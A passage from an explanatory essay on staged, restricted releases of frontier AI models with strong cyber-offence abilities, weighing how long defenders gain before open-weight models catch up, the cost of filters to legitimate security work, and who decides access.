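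The limits give defenders some time, but not much. Models with published weights trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. A full attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro, although a cheap attempt is worth less if it doesn't get as far. Half a year is enough to fix many flaws if the people responsible for the software have the best model during that time, but otherwise the delay mostly postpones the attacks.

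Defenders complain that filters cannot tell an honest security engineer from an attacker, because both ask the same questions. OpenAI accepts that its checks may slow or stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that a ChatGPT user may be able to review a flagged action, but a task running through the company's programming interface stops. A large bank can apply for special access and wait, but the contractor who looks after a village clinic's computers probably can't, even though the clinic is easier to attack.

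The Australian government doubts that most defenders lose much without frontier AI. It advised its own agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" and should fix neglected basics first, as iTnews reported in *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Haigh gave similar advice after the December test and admitted that none of it was new. The advice is convincing for an office that only runs software, but much less so for developers, who have to find unknown flaws before an attacker does.

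Staged releases also raise the question of who decides which organisations get access. Lawyers at Cravath, interviewed by Slaughter and May, note that restrictions on Mythos remained for organisations outside the United States even after the government lifted its order. They advise companies that depend on a single American provider to make contingency plans. *AI regulation in Australia must compel information from artificial intelligence companies* (2026), an opinion article published in The Australian Financial Review in April, argues that staged releases show how much power a few firms in San Francisco have over everyone else. A firm with early access can also sell better security products than a rival without it, even if the rival is just as safe to trust.

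Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that the future is safer if power is "broadly distributed". Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes their comparison with cars, which society made safer with better roads and seat belts without stopping people from driving. OpenAI can reconcile this with its limits on Astra only if the limits are temporary. The company or the government could publish who qualifies for early access, give priority to maintainers of widely used software in any friendly country, and set a date for opening access further. If open models are about seven months behind, a restriction that lasts much longer will mainly keep Astra from people who obey the rules.
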